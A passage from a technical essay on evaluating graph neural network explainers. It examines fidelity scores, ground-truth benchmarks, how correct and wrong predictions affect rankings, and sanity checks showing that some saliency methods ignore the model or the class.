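The left sides are the model scores for one input, and the right sides are the phenomenon scores. For any mask, the two versions of each score are therefore equal on every input, whether the model's prediction is correct or wrong.

With three or more classes, the phenomenon version is always equal or lower for both fid+ and fid−. When it is lower, it makes an explanation with the same mask look less necessary (fid+) or more sufficient (fid−), as it does for "A and B" and for link C in the table.

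Three of the five synthetic datasets in GraphFramEx have two classes, as does the eBay dataset. The choice between the formulas makes no difference for these datasets. The choice of target label could still lead the explainer to a different mask, but not if the explainer is a saliency method that discards the gradient's sign. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so their gradients are equal and opposite, and such a method returns the same map for both labels. The ten public real-world datasets have between three and seven classes, so the formulas can give different scores there.

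### Comparing explanations with marked reasons

Fidelity depends on how the model responds to graphs with parts missing, and these graphs may be unlike anything in its training data. Comparing explanations with a known answer avoids that problem. In a common benchmark, researchers generate a random graph of 300 nodes and attach 80 five-node "houses" to it. The network has to identify each node's position in a house, or recognise that the node isn't in one. For a node in a house, the whole house counts as the correct explanation.

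Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, measure the overlap with the Jaccard index:

JAC = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of marked items the explanation includes, FP (false positives) is the number of unmarked items it includes, and FN (false negatives) is the number of marked items it leaves out. If an input has several valid explanations, the counts are based on the one with the greatest overlap.

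Suppose the network classifies a house node as an ordinary node because of its links to four nodes outside the house. An accurate explanation would contain the node and those four neighbours. It would share one node with the house, include four outside it and omit four inside it, so it would score 1/9, or about 0.11. An explainer that always outlined the house would score 1, even though the house did not lead to the wrong label.

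Agarwal and colleagues note that a weak model may use an entirely different rationale from the marked one, and conclude that the marked explanation cannot then be used to judge an explainer. The same reasoning applies to a strong model's individual mistakes. A network that is right 95% of the time may rely on the houses when it is right and on something else when it is wrong.

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identified several more pitfalls, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises. One is that a network may treat a class as its default. It can learn to detect motif B and output the other class whenever it does not find B, without ever looking for the motif A that the benchmark marks. *DT+GNN* (2022) builds graph networks out of decision trees so that people can read their rules. One of its networks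 had to distinguish graphs with houses from graphs with cycles, and it learned only to recognise houses and classified graphs without them as cycles. If such a network missed a house and output "cycle", the reason would be its failure to detect the house, which no set of highlighted edges could show.

Redundant evidence causes a different problem. A house consists of a square with a triangle on top, and a network might need only the triangle to recognize it. An explanation that marked just the triangle would be accurate but would lose points because the ground truth includes the whole house. If something disrupted the triangle and the network made a mistake, the ground truth would not show which part had mattered.

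Faber and colleagues also warn that a trivial method may recover the marked answer. Amara and colleagues found this on the synthetic datasets, where personalised PageRank, which does not use the model, gave the most accurate explanations. The network may also be poorly trained, or its architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the marked motif, so a low score may reflect the network's faults rather than the explainer's.

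Despite their paper's title, Faber and colleagues still favored testing explanations against known answers. They proposed three synthetic benchmarks designed to avoid these pitfalls, because they trusted removal-based tests even less. Fidelity+, like occlusion, wrongly treats each of two motifs as unimportant when either alone would be enough. Amara and colleagues instead prefer fidelity, and their objection to known answers is also valid: the marked answers reflect how people constructed the labels, which need not match the network's logic.

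Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, made the known answers more realistic by building 15 benchmarks from patterns found in real molecular datasets. They chose patterns that distinguish the classes and that graph networks can learn, though a particular network may not have learned them. They describe the usual procedure as training a network to high accuracy before scoring its explanations. They also define an explanation as the part of the graph that drives the prediction towards the correct class, so a wrong prediction has no explanation in that sense.

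### A second right answer

Even a model with perfect accuracy may not use the features marked as the correct explanation. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and the best model of each kind classified every graph correctly. In three of the datasets, they found that the average number of links per node also separates the classes perfectly. In BA2grid, for example, the task is to detect a 3×3 grid attached to a random graph. Graphs without a grid averaged at most 1.93 links per node, while those with one averaged at least 2.20.

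They then marked the nodes with more than three links as an alternative correct explanation and scored the same models again. The score was the AUROC, which is 1 if an explanation ranks every marked node above every unmarked one and about 0.5 for a random ranking. On BA2grid, a method called CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, gave these results:

| Network | Score with the grid marked | Score with well-connected nodes marked |
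|---|---|---|
| GESN (recursive) | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| GIN (convolutional) | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| GC (convolutional) | 1.000 | 0.731 |

CAM probably scored lower on GESN because GESN counted links and CAM reported this accurately. Someone who knew only about the grid would have concluded that CAM works less well on GESN. The evidence from integrated gradients is weaker. With the new marking, its score also rose to 1 for GIN on BA2grid, although CAM's results suggest that GIN relied on the grid. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the constant node features in these datasets, which make gradients tend to favour well-connected nodes.

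All these predictions were correct. Suppose GESN receives a graph without a grid but with unusually many links, and outputs "grid". The well-connected nodes explain the error. The original benchmark provides nothing to compare them with, because the graph contains no grid to mark.

### The same explainer on different models

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, tested how far the score depends on the model. They trained a network to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays and used Grad-CAM to explain its predictions. They then fine-tuned one copy so that its heat maps matched the regions radiologists had marked, and another so that its heat maps highlighted other areas. The hit rate is the share of images in which the most strongly highlighted point falls inside the marked region. AUC measures how well a model separates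 patients with a condition from those without it.

| Condition | Model | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Tuned towards the marks | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Tuned away from the marks | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Tuned towards the marks | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Tuned away from the marks | 0.87 | 0.00 |

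Two models with the same AUC and the same explainer had hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00 for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such a test mainly evaluates the model, and that its results apply to the combination of model and explainer.

The experiment does not show what the tuned models used. The fine-tuning acted directly on the heat maps, so it may have changed the maps' appearance more than how the models reached their predictions. Either way, a low hit rate does not show that Grad-CAM is a poor explainer. To judge the explainer separately from the model, an experimenter has to know what the model relied on, for instance by planting the cause of its prediction.

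### Reproducing the wrong label

Some studies treat the model's own output as the standard, even when it is wrong. *GANExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to generate explanations and another to evaluate them. It measures explanation accuracy as the share of test cases in which the model gives the explanation alone the same label as the full graph. This equals 1 − fid− in the model version, so it tests whether the explanation is sufficient for the prediction but not whether it is necessary.

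Li and colleagues give the example of a molecule from a dataset of compounds labeled by whether they cause mutations. Its true label was 1, but the model predicted 0. They reduced the molecule to 15 edges with each of three explainers and ran the model on the resulting subgraphs. The model again predicted 0 for the subgraphs from GNNExplainer and GANExplainer, so they called those correct. It predicted a different label for the subgraph from Gem, so they called that one "incorrect". That label must have been the true one, 1, because there are only two classes.

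This is the right target for explaining the model, but the test is very easy to pass. The model has to output either 0 or 1 for any subgraph, however uninformative. If 0 is its default, every subgraph without strong evidence for 1 will pass, including one chosen at random. The comparison did not include a control that drew many random 15-edge subgraphs from the same molecule and counted how many yielded 0. If most of them did, the success of GNNExplainer and GANExplainer would mean little. GANExplainer also had an advantage on this test because its training penalised differences between the model's outputs on the explanation and on the full graph.

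In *ACGAN-GNNExplainer*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) present a similar case with a successor to that method. The model had misclassified a compound from a cancer-screening dataset, and each explainer kept half of the compound's edges. They considered only the new method's explanation correct. The new method tended to leave out a ring containing chlorine, which the other methods included. They did not report whether removing the selected edges changed the prediction, so the example does not show that those edges caused the error.

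They also point out that the new method's explanations look most like the "real" ones. But they produced the "real" explanations by occlusion, so these have the same weaknesses as occlusion. The new method was also trained on explanations made by occlusion, so the resemblance is mainly evidence that it learned to imitate occlusion.

In the same study's averages for the benchmark with houses, explanation accuracy and fidelity− add up to about 0.94 for every method and explanation size. This would happen if the model were 94% accurate and both measures used the true label. It does not fit the written definition of explanation accuracy, which is agreement with the model. Under that definition, a score of 1.00 would mean that every explanation reproduced the model's label, so fidelity− would be 0. With nine edges, the new method has an explanation accuracy of 1.00 but a fidelity− of −0.0588.

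The scores are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests a test set of 34 nodes. Most likely, the model misclassified two of them but predicted the correct labels when given only their explanations. Under the written definition, those two explanations are failures, yet the reported accuracy is perfect. This study's formula for fidelity− has no absolute value, so the two corrected predictions improve the score to −2/34, whereas they would worsen it to +2/34 in Amara and colleagues' phenomenon version.

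## What happens to the scores when correct and wrong predictions are separated or mixed?

Most comparisons of explainers report one average score per method over a set of test inputs. Unless the model is perfect, it gets some of those inputs wrong, so the average depends on the model's error rate as well as on the explainer. Amara and colleagues separated correct and wrong predictions to see how much difference this makes.

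### The GraphFramEx experiment

The models were graph convolutional networks, which average features over neighbouring nodes. Amara and colleagues explained the predictions for 100 test nodes in each dataset, used five random seeds, and kept the ten highest-weighted edges of each explanation. The explainers included saliency, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and the baselines that ignore the model.

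The networks' accuracy varied greatly. It was 0.926 on a graph of Facebook pages, and 0.803 and 0.676 on Cora and CiteSeer, where the task is to predict a scientific paper's subject from its text and citations. On Actor, a graph of film actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages, it was only 0.286, compared with about 0.2 for random guessing among the five classes. Because most predictions on Actor are wrong, an average over all its nodes is mostly a score for explanations of mistakes.

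Amara and colleagues scored correct and wrong predictions separately for five of the real datasets. Scores were lower on the wrong predictions, and they judged that only saliency could explain the model on these. They concluded that mixing the two groups "will necessarily reduce the scores". Saliency's success cannot be due to gradients alone, because integrated gradients and Grad-CAM also use gradients and did not succeed on the wrong predictions.

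Amara and colleagues do not report which five datasets they used, how many nodes the networks misclassified, or how confident the networks were. The number of misclassified nodes determines how precise the result can be. If they drew the 100 nodes at random, Facebook would supply about 7 misclassified nodes and Actor about 71. Under label-based fidelity, each node counts as 0 or 1, so a single node would move Facebook's average by 0.14. For a true value of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.19 with 7 nodes and 0.06 with 71. The five seeds reduce this uncertainty only if they bring in new nodes or new networks. Rerunning an explainer on the same seven nodes measures only how much its output varies.

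The choice of datasets could even create a drop by itself. Imagine an explainer that scores 0.8 on every node of an easy dataset and 0.4 on every node of a hard one, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The network is 90% accurate on the easy dataset and 30% accurate on the hard one, and each supplies 100 nodes. Pooling the nodes gives these averages:

correct: (90 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4) / 120 = 0.70

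wrong: (10 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.4) / 80 = 0.45

The explainer appears to do much worse on errors only because most of the errors come from the hard dataset. Averaging within each dataset first would give 0.6 for both correct and wrong predictions. Convincing evidence that the explainer does worse on errors would therefore show a drop within individual datasets.

### Frauds that the network caught

On the eBay graph, Amara and colleagues examined only frauds that the network had classified correctly, and GNNExplainer performed best. This result is compatible with saliency's success on wrong predictions, because the data and the kind of prediction both differ. Still, it shows that a company could choose a different explainer depending on which predictions it tested.

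A fraud detector can flag an honest transaction or miss a fraudulent one, and the eBay study includes neither kind of mistake. Investigators may spend most of their time on false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transactions are fraudulent, and the detector catches 80% of the frauds but also flags 2% of the honest transactions. It then flags 80 frauds and 198 honest transactions, so about 71% of its flags are wrong. GNNExplainer's result would apply to the 80 frauds, but it is unknown whether GNNExplainer would also be the best choice for the 198 false alarms.

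### How mixing can reverse a ranking

For a score that is an ordinary average over inputs, the effect of mixing is simple. If e is the share of wrong predictions, then

mixed score = (1 − e) × score on correct + e × score on wrong

Mixing wrong predictions with correct ones gives a lower score than correct predictions alone if the explainer does worse on the wrong ones, and a higher score if it does better. Amara and colleagues describe the mixed score as "necessarily" lower, but that depends on the drop they observed on wrong predictions.

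A lower score would do little harm if every explainer lost the same amount, since the ranking would stay the same. But explainers can lose different amounts. Take two invented methods. Method A scores 0.72 on correct predictions and 0.30 on wrong ones, while method B scores 0.66 and 0.50. Their mixed scores are

A: 0.72 − 0.42e

B: 0.66 − 0.16e

These are equal when e = 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. Method A leads when the model makes fewer errors than that, and method B leads when it makes more. With the accuracies from GraphFramEx, the same two methods would compare as follows:

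| Dataset | Model accuracy | Mixed score, A | Mixed score, B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.926 | 0.69 | 0.65 | A |
| Cora | 0.803 | 0.64 | 0.63 | A |
| CiteSeer | 0.676 | 0.58 | 0.61 | B |
| Actor | 0.286 | 0.42 | 0.55 | B |

Methods A and B are the same in every row. Someone who saw only the mixed scores might conclude that A suits Facebook pages and B suits actors, when the only difference is how often the networks are wrong. Retraining a network could reverse the ranking on a single dataset, even if both explainers were as good as before on each group.

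Chance can also change which method ranks first in a small sample. At Cora's accuracy, 100 random nodes contain about 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Method B ranks first if the sample contains 24 or more errors, which would happen in about one sample in six.

### How mixing can raise a score

The characterization score, by contrast, can be higher for a mix of correct and wrong predictions than for either group alone, because Amara and colleagues average fidelity+ and fidelity− over all the inputs before taking the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−. Suppose an explainer has a fidelity+ of 0.9 and a 1 − fidelity− of 0.3 on correct predictions, and the reverse on wrong ones. It scores 0.45 on each group. In an equal mix, both values average 0.6, so the score is 0.60.

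The mixed score can rise even when the explainer does worse on errors. If the values stay at 0.9 and 0.3 for correct predictions but are 0.2 and 0.8 for wrong ones, the explanations of wrong predictions score 0.32. When 20% of the predictions are wrong, the averages over all predictions are 0.76 and 0.40, and the mixed score is 0.52, compared with 0.45 for correct predictions alone.

This happens because pooling can balance low necessity in one group against low sufficiency in the other. The pooled harmonic mean is always at least the weighted average of the groups' harmonic means, and the two are equal only when the ratio of fid+ to 1 − fid− is the same in both groups. The pooled score is certain to fall only if wrong predictions score lower than correct ones on both fid+ and 1 − fid−.

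Opposite patterns like these could easily arise in a citation network. For example, two papers might each have 20 citation links, with each link adding 0.1 to the predicted class's lead. The first paper's text adds another 1.5 to that lead, and the prediction is correct. The second paper's text favours the true class by 1.5, but the links outweigh the text and cause an error.

| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
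|---|---|---|
| Lead of the predicted class on the full graph | 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Lead with only ten links | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| fid+ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − fid− | 1 | 0 |

Each explanation contains ten of the twenty links, so removing it or keeping only it leaves ten links and has the same effect on the label. The correctly classified paper keeps its label both times, so its explanation is sufficient but not necessary. The misclassified paper's label changes both times, so its explanation is necessary but not sufficient. A test set containing only one of these kinds of paper would have a characterization score of 0. An equal mix would score 0.5, and a mix with 20% errors would score 0.32. Any ten links, even ones chosen at random, would produce these scores.

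Calculating the score for each input and then averaging would avoid the problem. With label-based fidelity, each input would score 1 if its explanation was both necessary and sufficient, and 0 otherwise. The citation example would then score 0 however the groups were mixed. The earlier example with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 would score between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with a characterization score of 0.45, because only 20% to 30% of its explanations could have both properties.

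The misclassified paper also shows that an explainer can score low on an error without having chosen badly. Many weak links together cause the mistake, and no set of ten can reproduce it. A set of 16 or more could, because their combined weight would exceed the 1.5 from the text. If errors tend to have more diffuse causes than correct predictions, a ten-link limit will penalise explanations of errors more heavily.

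### A test that found no drop

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, did not find lower scores on wrong predictions. In their main experiment, they attacked explainers by searching for small changes to a graph that would alter the explanations but leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Changing an average of three to seven edges lowered the accuracy of PGExplainer's explanations by 0.09 to 0.27, depending on the dataset, and changed at most 0.2% of the predicted labels.

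Before running the attack, they checked whether explanation accuracy depended on whether the model was right. They used seven synthetic graphs with between 59 and 1,018 nodes, made with a generator that Agarwal and colleagues designed to avoid known pitfalls, such as redundant evidence. The model was a graph convolutional network with two layers:

f(A, X) = softmax(Ã σ(Ã X W₁) W₂)

X contains the node features, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrix Ã contains the edges and a link from every node to itself. Each node had one of two labels, and the correct explanation was a marked house or circle. The score was the Jaccard overlap between the marked edges and the quarter of edges that the explainer ranked highest.

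Li and colleagues compared the distributions of these scores for correctly and wrongly classified nodes on each dataset, and saw no notable difference. They present this as evidence against Faber and colleagues, who warned that judging explainers on wrongly classified nodes is unfair because the model may not have used the marked explanation there. Li and colleagues compared plotted distributions without a statistical test, so they could have missed a modest difference.

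The result has at least two possible explanations. The network may have used the house but made the wrong prediction from it, in which case outlining the house is a fair account of the error. Alternatively, PGExplainer may outline houses regardless of what the network does. Because it learns from many nodes at once, it could learn to treat house edges as important and highlight them even for a node where they did not affect the prediction.

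Under the second possibility, overlap and fidelity could give opposite results for the same explanation. In the earlier example, a network misclassifies a house node because of the node's links outside the house. An explainer that outlines the house gets a perfect overlap score. But removing the house leaves the misleading links in place, so the wrong label remains and fid+ is 0. Keeping only the house yields the true label, so fid− is 1. Both are the worst possible fidelity scores. On a correctly classified node, the same explainer could score perfectly on all three measures, so its fidelity would differ between correct and wrong predictions but its overlap would not.

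Deleting the marked house from wrongly classified nodes would help distinguish the two possibilities. If the error disappeared, the house probably contributed to it. If the error remained, the house was not necessary for it, although it might still have contributed alongside other evidence for the same label. Li and colleagues did not measure fidelity, so their experiment cannot show which is right.

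The two studies also differ in several other ways that could affect the result:

| | Amara and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Five real graphs | Seven synthetic graphs |
| Classes | Three to seven | Two |
| Explainers | Several, including saliency and PGExplainer | PGExplainer |
| Size of explanation | Ten edges | Top quarter of edges |
| Score | Whether the model's label changes | Overlap with a marked shape |
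| Result on wrong predictions | Lower scores | No notable difference |

On real graphs, a model can make errors that no set of edges explains. For example, a misclassified paper in Cora may contain words that are typical of another subject. Deleting edges does not remove those words, because a graph convolutional network always includes a node's own features. The wrong label may therefore stay the same whichever edges are deleted, which gives a fid+ of 0 for any explainer that selects only edges. Edges are more likely to affect the prediction in a synthetic graph whose labels depend on shapes.

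Explanations did worse on wrong predictions in Amara and colleagues' real graphs when the score depended on the model's response, but not noticeably worse in Li and colleagues' synthetic graphs when the score depended on marked shapes. Li and colleagues did not test saliency, so their result neither supports nor weakens the finding that saliency did best on wrong predictions.

### Low confidence as a rival explanation

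Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so low confidence could explain a drop in scores on wrong predictions. If it does, scores would also drop on correct predictions that the model was unsure about. Amara and colleagues do not report confidence, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of low confidence from the effect of being wrong.

The effect of the model's confidence depends on which score is used. A probability-based fid+ for the predicted class cannot exceed the probability that the model originally gave that class. With seven classes, a model might choose a label with a probability of 0.35, so even a perfect explanation of that prediction could score at most 0.35. An explanation of a prediction made with a probability of 0.95 could score up to 0.95. On this measure, low-confidence predictions score lower than high-confidence ones even if the explainer is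 equally good on both.

Label-based fidelity has no such ceiling, but it depends on the predicted class's lead. Removing links that contributed slightly more than 0.5 changes the label if the lead is 0.5, but not if the lead is 4. Low confidence therefore tends to raise both fid+, which makes explanations look more necessary, and fid−, which makes them look less sufficient. The citation example above follows this pattern, with a lead of 0.5 for the misclassified paper and 3.5 for the correctly classified one.

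In their attack experiments, Li and colleagues grouped nodes by the probability of the predicted class. On a graph with 299 nodes, the attack changed this probability by an average of 0.353 for nodes that began between 0.5 and 0.6, but by only 0.003 for those that began at 0.9 or above. The attack altered nearly twice as many edges in the lower-probability group (7.1 compared with 3.8), but the change in probability was more than 100 times as large.

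Confidence had the opposite effect on overlap with the marked shapes. In all seven datasets, the nodes with a confidence of at least 0.9 had the lowest explanation accuracy of the five groups. The table compares them with the least confident nodes in four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Confidence 0.5–0.6 | Confidence 0.9–1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Syn2 (299 nodes) | 0.694 | 0.546 |
| Syn4 (511 nodes) | 0.500 | 0.416 |
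| Syn6 (492 nodes) | 0.413 | 0.291 |
| Syn7 (1,018 nodes) | 0.428 | 0.401 |

The reason is unclear. One possibility is that when a network is almost certain, many different subgraphs reproduce its output, so PGExplainer's training does little to single out the marked shape. Li and colleagues also found that explanations were less accurate for nodes with more links. If the nodes with the most confident predictions also had the most links, this could explain part of the pattern.

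This complicates their finding that wrong predictions did not have lower scores. If the model was unsure about most of the nodes it got wrong, their low confidence would have raised their expected scores, which could have hidden a real drop. A rough calculation for Syn2 assumes that the five confidence groups are the same size and that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that 45% of the nodes in the 0.5–0.6 group are wrong but only 5% of those in the top group. If being wrong had no effect of its own, the scores for the five groups would then imply an average of about 0.70 for wrong nodes and 0.66 for correct ones. Being wrong could therefore lower scores by about 0.04 without any difference appearing in the overall comparison.

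A fairer test would compare correct and wrong predictions that have similar confidence and similar numbers of edges. It would also score random explanations separately in each group, because removing a random set of edges can easily change a low-confidence prediction. For example, if an explainer's fid+ rose from 0.4 on correct predictions to 0.6 on wrong ones, while the random baseline rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the explainer's advantage over chance would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1.

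Whether to adjust for confidence depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how well an explainer will work on a model's actual errors should use the unadjusted scores, because those errors tend to have low confidence. The adjustment is needed to support the stronger claim that being wrong itself makes a prediction harder to explain. Adjusting also draws attention to confident errors, which are especially useful for debugging because a low-confidence warning would miss them.

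### Which predictions researchers include

Researchers have no standard rule for handling wrong predictions. Li and colleagues pooled all nodes for their main results after finding no notable difference between correctly and wrongly predicted ones. Fontanesi and colleagues' definition of an explanation excludes wrong predictions, and other researchers leave them out.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) presents APEX, an attribution method designed together with the graph network it explains. Following GraphFramEx, the evaluation measures both necessity and sufficiency. It compares APEX with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and FlowX on the same graphs and with explanations of matching size, which makes the comparison fairer. The evaluation includes only correctly classified test graphs. This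 avoids any doubt about the target label, but it means the results cannot show whether APEX would help explain a wrong prediction.

Researchers can also filter the inputs less directly. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers methods that look for a small change to a graph that would alter the model's prediction. It measures success against the model's original label, whether or not that label was correct. But it averages measures such as the size of the change only over the inputs for which a method found a counterfactual.

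This can favour a method that fails on difficult inputs. Suppose 50 predictions need two edge changes and another 50 need eight. A method that solves all 100 has an average size of 5, while a method that solves only the easy ones has an average of 2. The second average looks better, although that method found nothing for half the inputs. The study reports the success rate separately, as "validity", so readers can detect this problem, but they still would not know how many wrong predictions each average included. If wrong predictions are closer to a change of label, they are probably easier to solve and will make up a larger share of the weaker method's average.

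*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) applies versions of GNNExplainer to a network that classifies signals from a neutrino detector. It analyzes 16 graphs on which the network performed poorly, the worst eight on each of two criteria. GNNExplainer had difficulty finding useful subgraphs, which the paper attributes to the large number of redundant edges. Redundant edges would presumably cause difficulty on well-classified graphs too, but the analysis has no matching set of those, so it cannot show whether the network's poor performance caused the difficulty.

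Papers often use a single error as an illustration. *SliceGX* (2025) introduces an explainer that works layer by layer, reports its average fidelity across several datasets, and then examines one fraudulent node that a network had classified as benign, the kind of missed fraud that the eBay study left out. The explainer traces the error to the third layer, which suggests two fixes that a developer could test, either fine-tuning that layer or using a network with only two layers. One chosen example cannot show how often the method would identify the right layer.

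### What it costs to leave errors out

Excluding wrong predictions removes a different share of each dataset. With the networks in GraphFramEx, it would remove about 7% of the nodes in Facebook, 32% in CiteSeer and 71% in Actor. The remaining Actor nodes would be the minority that a weak network classified correctly, perhaps sometimes by luck, so a good score on them would be little evidence of how the network usually behaves.

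It also makes models harder to compare. Suppose one network classifies 60 easy inputs correctly, and a better network classifies those 60 plus 20 difficult ones correctly. If an explainer scores 0.8 on the easy inputs and 0.4 on the difficult ones, its average is 0.80 for the weaker network and 0.70 for the better one. The better network appears harder to explain only because it was right more often. Using only the 60 inputs that both networks classified correctly would fix this, but it would discard even more data.

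The most practical problem affects people who use a model after its release. They usually don't know which predictions are correct, so they cannot restrict themselves to the explanations that the benchmark covered. Method A from the earlier example scores 0.72 on correct predictions, but its explanations would average 0.58 for a user of a model with CiteSeer's error rate. A benchmark that included only correct predictions would also rank A above B, although B would do better on the predictions that this user receives.

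Pooling correct and wrong predictions is no better for a developer who wants to investigate errors, because a high score on many correct predictions can hide a poor score on a few wrong ones. On Facebook, method A scores 0.69 on the mixed predictions but only 0.30 on the wrong ones. Researchers can serve both kinds of user by reporting fid+ and fid− separately for correct and wrong predictions, with the number of inputs in each group. Readers could then calculate the mixed characterization score for any error rate, which they can't do from the two groups' characterization scores alone.

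## Are model-aware methods favoured, and would that be a bias?

From saliency's success on wrong predictions, Amara and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion: papers that test explainers on imperfect models are "naturally biased towards gradient-based methods". Hardly any model is perfect, so this would affect most published comparisons. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When a prediction is wrong, the predicted label does not match the true one, so an explanation can only reveal the model's logic.
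2. Model-aware methods use the model's internals and "will always explain the logic before the phenomenon".
3. Papers usually test explainers on a mixture of correct and wrong predictions.
4. The wrong predictions in the mixture therefore favour gradient-based methods.

The claim about wrong predictions is right as long as the explainer's target is the predicted label, as it usually is. The claim about model-aware methods is weaker. Even if these methods always explain the model's logic, they have an advantage only if model-agnostic methods explain it less well, and Amara and colleagues give little reason to expect that.

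### Does access to the internals explain the result?

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM also use gradients but did not do as well as saliency, so how a method uses gradients may matter more than whether it has access to them. In Cora, for example, each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives no credit to an absent word, because it multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is 0, whereas saliency gives credit if adding the word would change the score. Grad-CAM uses the last layer's embeddings, in which message passing has already mixed information from neighbouring nodes. Amara and colleagues did not test whether these differences explain their result.

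Black-box methods also depend on the model and can take the predicted label as their target. In the husky example, removing one feature at a time was enough to identify the snow as the cause of the error, without access to the weights.

If wrong predictions favoured gradient-based methods, saliency's lead over occlusion should tend to grow with the model's error rate. Amara and colleagues compared the two methods on ten real datasets. When the aim was to explain the model, occlusion did better on Facebook, Wisconsin and Actor, where the networks' accuracies were 0.926, 0.535 and 0.286. Accuracy averaged 0.58 on these three datasets and 0.62 on the other seven, so there is no sign that occlusion does better where networks make fewer errors. Actor should have been saliency's best case, since most predictions on it are wrong. Ten datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence, but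 they do not support a general bias.

On the correctly classified eBay frauds, perturbation-based methods as a group did better than gradient-based ones. Amara and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's lead to its separate masks for edges and node features, whereas saliency and integrated gradients derive their edge scores from node scores. That difference would apply to wrong predictions too, so the result doesn't show that removing the errors removes the gradient-based methods' advantage.

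### Randomising the weights

A method can use a network's internals and still produce explanations that barely depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. As the network loses what it learned, its explanations should change. The test randomised Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 stages, and was also applied to smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

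In another test, a network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its explanations resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the explanations reveal nothing about the real relationship between images and labels.

Saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

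Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of the object after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions changed. A linear model with four pixels and a black baseline shows how this can happen:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights (saliency) | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Random weights (saliency) | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
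| Integrated gradients, trained | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, random | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the pixel's brightness, so black pixels get no credit whatever their weights are. It ranks the pixels identically for both models if signs are ignored (a rank correlation of 1), but in reverse order if signs are included (−1). With saliency, the most important pixel changes from the third to the second. Signs are especially important for a wrong prediction because they separate the evidence for the wrong label from the evidence against it, and a heat map of absolute values doesn't show that difference.

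### Why some methods ignore the class

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows mathematically why guided backpropagation fails. Its simplest case is a network with one layer of random filters, which respond to small patches of the image. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the filters' responses, and the weights are negative as often as positive. Saliency uses these weights as they are, so it produces random noise that changes with the class.

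Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights. Every class has many of these, spread over many filters, so the result is close to an average of all the filters that responded to each patch. A filter responds to patches that resemble it, so this average resembles the patch. The map s_k then approximately reproduces the image x, whichever class the user chose:

s_k(x) ≈ x

For small colour filters of 3 × 3 pixels, about a thousand filters are enough for a close match. Nie and colleagues saw the same contrast in a trained VGG-16 network. The saliency map of a tabby cat changed greatly with the class, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

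Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related failure in methods that send a relevance score backwards through the network, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One common version passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

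(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv)c

The vector v contains the user's choice of class, but it affects only the size of the result. The direction is always c, and scaling the map for display removes the size.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that at every layer, each of two units passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. The table gives the share of relevance that reaches the first input:

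| Layers | Explaining class A | Explaining class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

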